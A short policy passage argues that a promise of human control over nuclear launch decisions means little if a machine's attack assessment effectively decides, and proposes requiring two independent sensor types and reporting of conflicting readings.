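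A promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons leaves open much of what happens before that decision. A president could order a launch after reading a machine's assessment that an attack was certain, with no time to question it. The government would have kept its promise, even though the machine's assessment had largely determined the decision. A stricter promise would require evidence from at least two kinds of sensor that don't share a computer, and require officers to tell the leader when the readings conflict. Other countries would find this hard to verify, but a government could adopt it alone and be safer from its own false alarms.
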